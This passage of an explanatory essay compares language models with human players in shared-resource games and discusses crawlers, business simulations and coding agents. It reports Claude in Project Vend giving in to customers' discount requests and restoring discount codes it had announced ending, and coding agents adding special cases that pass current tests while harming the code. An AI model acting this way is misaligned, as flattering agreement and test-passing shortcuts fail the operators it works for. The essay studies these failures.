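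The orchard game draws its rewards and regrowth speeds from about 60 million combinations, so a model can't rely on a memorised answer. But the model may still have learned that players in such games tend to take too much. This could have added to the Opus agents' distrust of one another, although they became so pessimistic only after two trials together.

### People empty shared pools too

Whether models are more short-sighted than people depends on the task and the model. Human groups don't set a high standard. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), groups of four people shared a pool of money for up to 40 rounds. Each round, every player received some of the money and decided how much to return to the pool, where it would grow. The players couldn't talk and didn't know how long the game would last.

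Only 5 per cent of groups still had a pool and all four players at the end when everyone received an equal share, compared with 30 per cent when shares depended partly on how much each player had put back. These figures show that depletion isn't unique to language models, but they aren't comparable with GovSim's survival rates, because the rules are too different and GovSim's agents can talk.

Montero-Porras and colleagues offer a more direct comparison with their single-round game, in which four players can each take up to 30 tokens. The group earns most if each player takes about 11.5, while self-interested players would settle on about 18.4. People in a matching experiment took 14.4 on average in their first round. If all four players took that amount, the group would earn about 94 per cent of the maximum.

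The models' choices were more extreme than people's. With no number pre-filled, three of the seven models gave 30 the highest probability of the six amounts tested from 0 to 30, and the other four gave it to 0. If four players each take 30, they lose 21 apiece, and if they all take nothing, they earn nothing. Pre-filling the cooperative amount of 11 lowered the average by 5.5 tokens for models and 1.5 for people. Pre-filling 23 had a smaller effect on models than on people, raising the average by 3.3 tokens for models and 5.4 for people.

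These results don't measure short-sightedness, because the game lasted a single round and the models had no later rounds to consider. The comparison with humans may also be unfair to the models, which had to answer without reasoning first, while the human players in *Defaults* (2024), which used a ten-round version of the game, could try out choices on an on-screen calculator.

Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, compared people with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in a longer game about a settlement on Mars. Five players share infrastructure that wears out, and the game ends if they let it decline too far. Some cards give a player points but damage the infrastructure. The researchers gave the model personality descriptions matching four groups of people from the original human study. The table gives the share of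 cards played that earned points but damaged the infrastructure.

| Personality | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 15% | 14.3% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 13% | 14% |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 7% | 11.5% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 4% | 8% |

The model put the groups in the same order as the human data, but with larger differences between them. In three of the four groups, it played harmful cards less often than people did. The game is fairly obscure, so the model was less likely to be repeating a known result. But the prompts told the model what kind of person to be, so this tests how well it plays a role.

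Models also differ from people in how they respond to repetition. People typically contribute about half their money in the first round of a public goods game and about 15 per cent by the last. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, eight of 11 small models started close to the human level, but none ended there, and seven contributed more at the end than at the beginning.

In the other comparisons, some models took far more as king than people did, several managed the beer game at lower cost than students, and models often gave more patient answers than people on questionnaires about money. The evidence supports the claim that many models fall short of the best possible play, but not that models in general are more short-sighted than people. Having five people play GovSim's lake scenario with the same prompt and monthly discussion as the models would allow a much better comparison.

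### Shops, crawlers and code

The web may be the closest parallel outside these games to an overfished lake. Willis and colleagues mention cases in which crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, overloaded small code-hosting sites while collecting training data for language models. The traffic accidentally took some of the sites down.

The operators' incentives are enough to explain why crawlers download so fast. A company that downloads quickly gets the data, while the website's owner pays for the traffic and the website's users lose access. A crawler can be an ordinary program with a fixed speed, so these incidents aren't evidence about how language models reason unless a model chose the speed.

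Models may soon make more choices of this kind. Willis and colleagues describe many AI assistants using one online service, which slows down for everybody when they send too many requests. The assistants act too quickly for their users to approve every request. Researchers could test whether an agent whose job depends on such a service sends fewer requests after a warning about the slowdown. If it did, it probably had not foreseen the problem on its own.

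Long business simulations come closer to real work. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models manage a simulated vending-machine business over a very long run, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant. These failures were not clearly connected to when the model's working memory filled up. Like the errors in the inventory experiments, they look more like losing track of delayed events than impatience.

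In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. An employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claude announced that it would end the discount codes, but brought them back within days.

An agent meant to make a profit is being short-sighted when it gives up income to please the current customer. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the main problem was that it gave too much weight to pleasing customers, and clearer instructions might have helped. Both experiments used models well over a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

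Coding agents face a similar choice when they can fix a bug quickly by copying a block of code or adding a special case. The fix passes the current tests but makes the next change harder. Whether that is short-sighted depends on the agent's instructions. If the task was only to make a failing test pass, the agent did what its operator wanted, and any later problems result from a badly chosen goal. If the agent was also told to keep the code easy to maintain, it failed to meet its own objective.

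Most tests of coding ability can't detect this failure, because they end when the code works. A better test would have agents add a series of features to their own earlier code. Half of the agents would be told about all the features at the start, and the other half would be told about each feature only when it was due. If the informed agents wrote better early code, that would suggest they can plan for later changes they know about. If they took the same shortcuts as the others, a lack of information would probably not be the cause.
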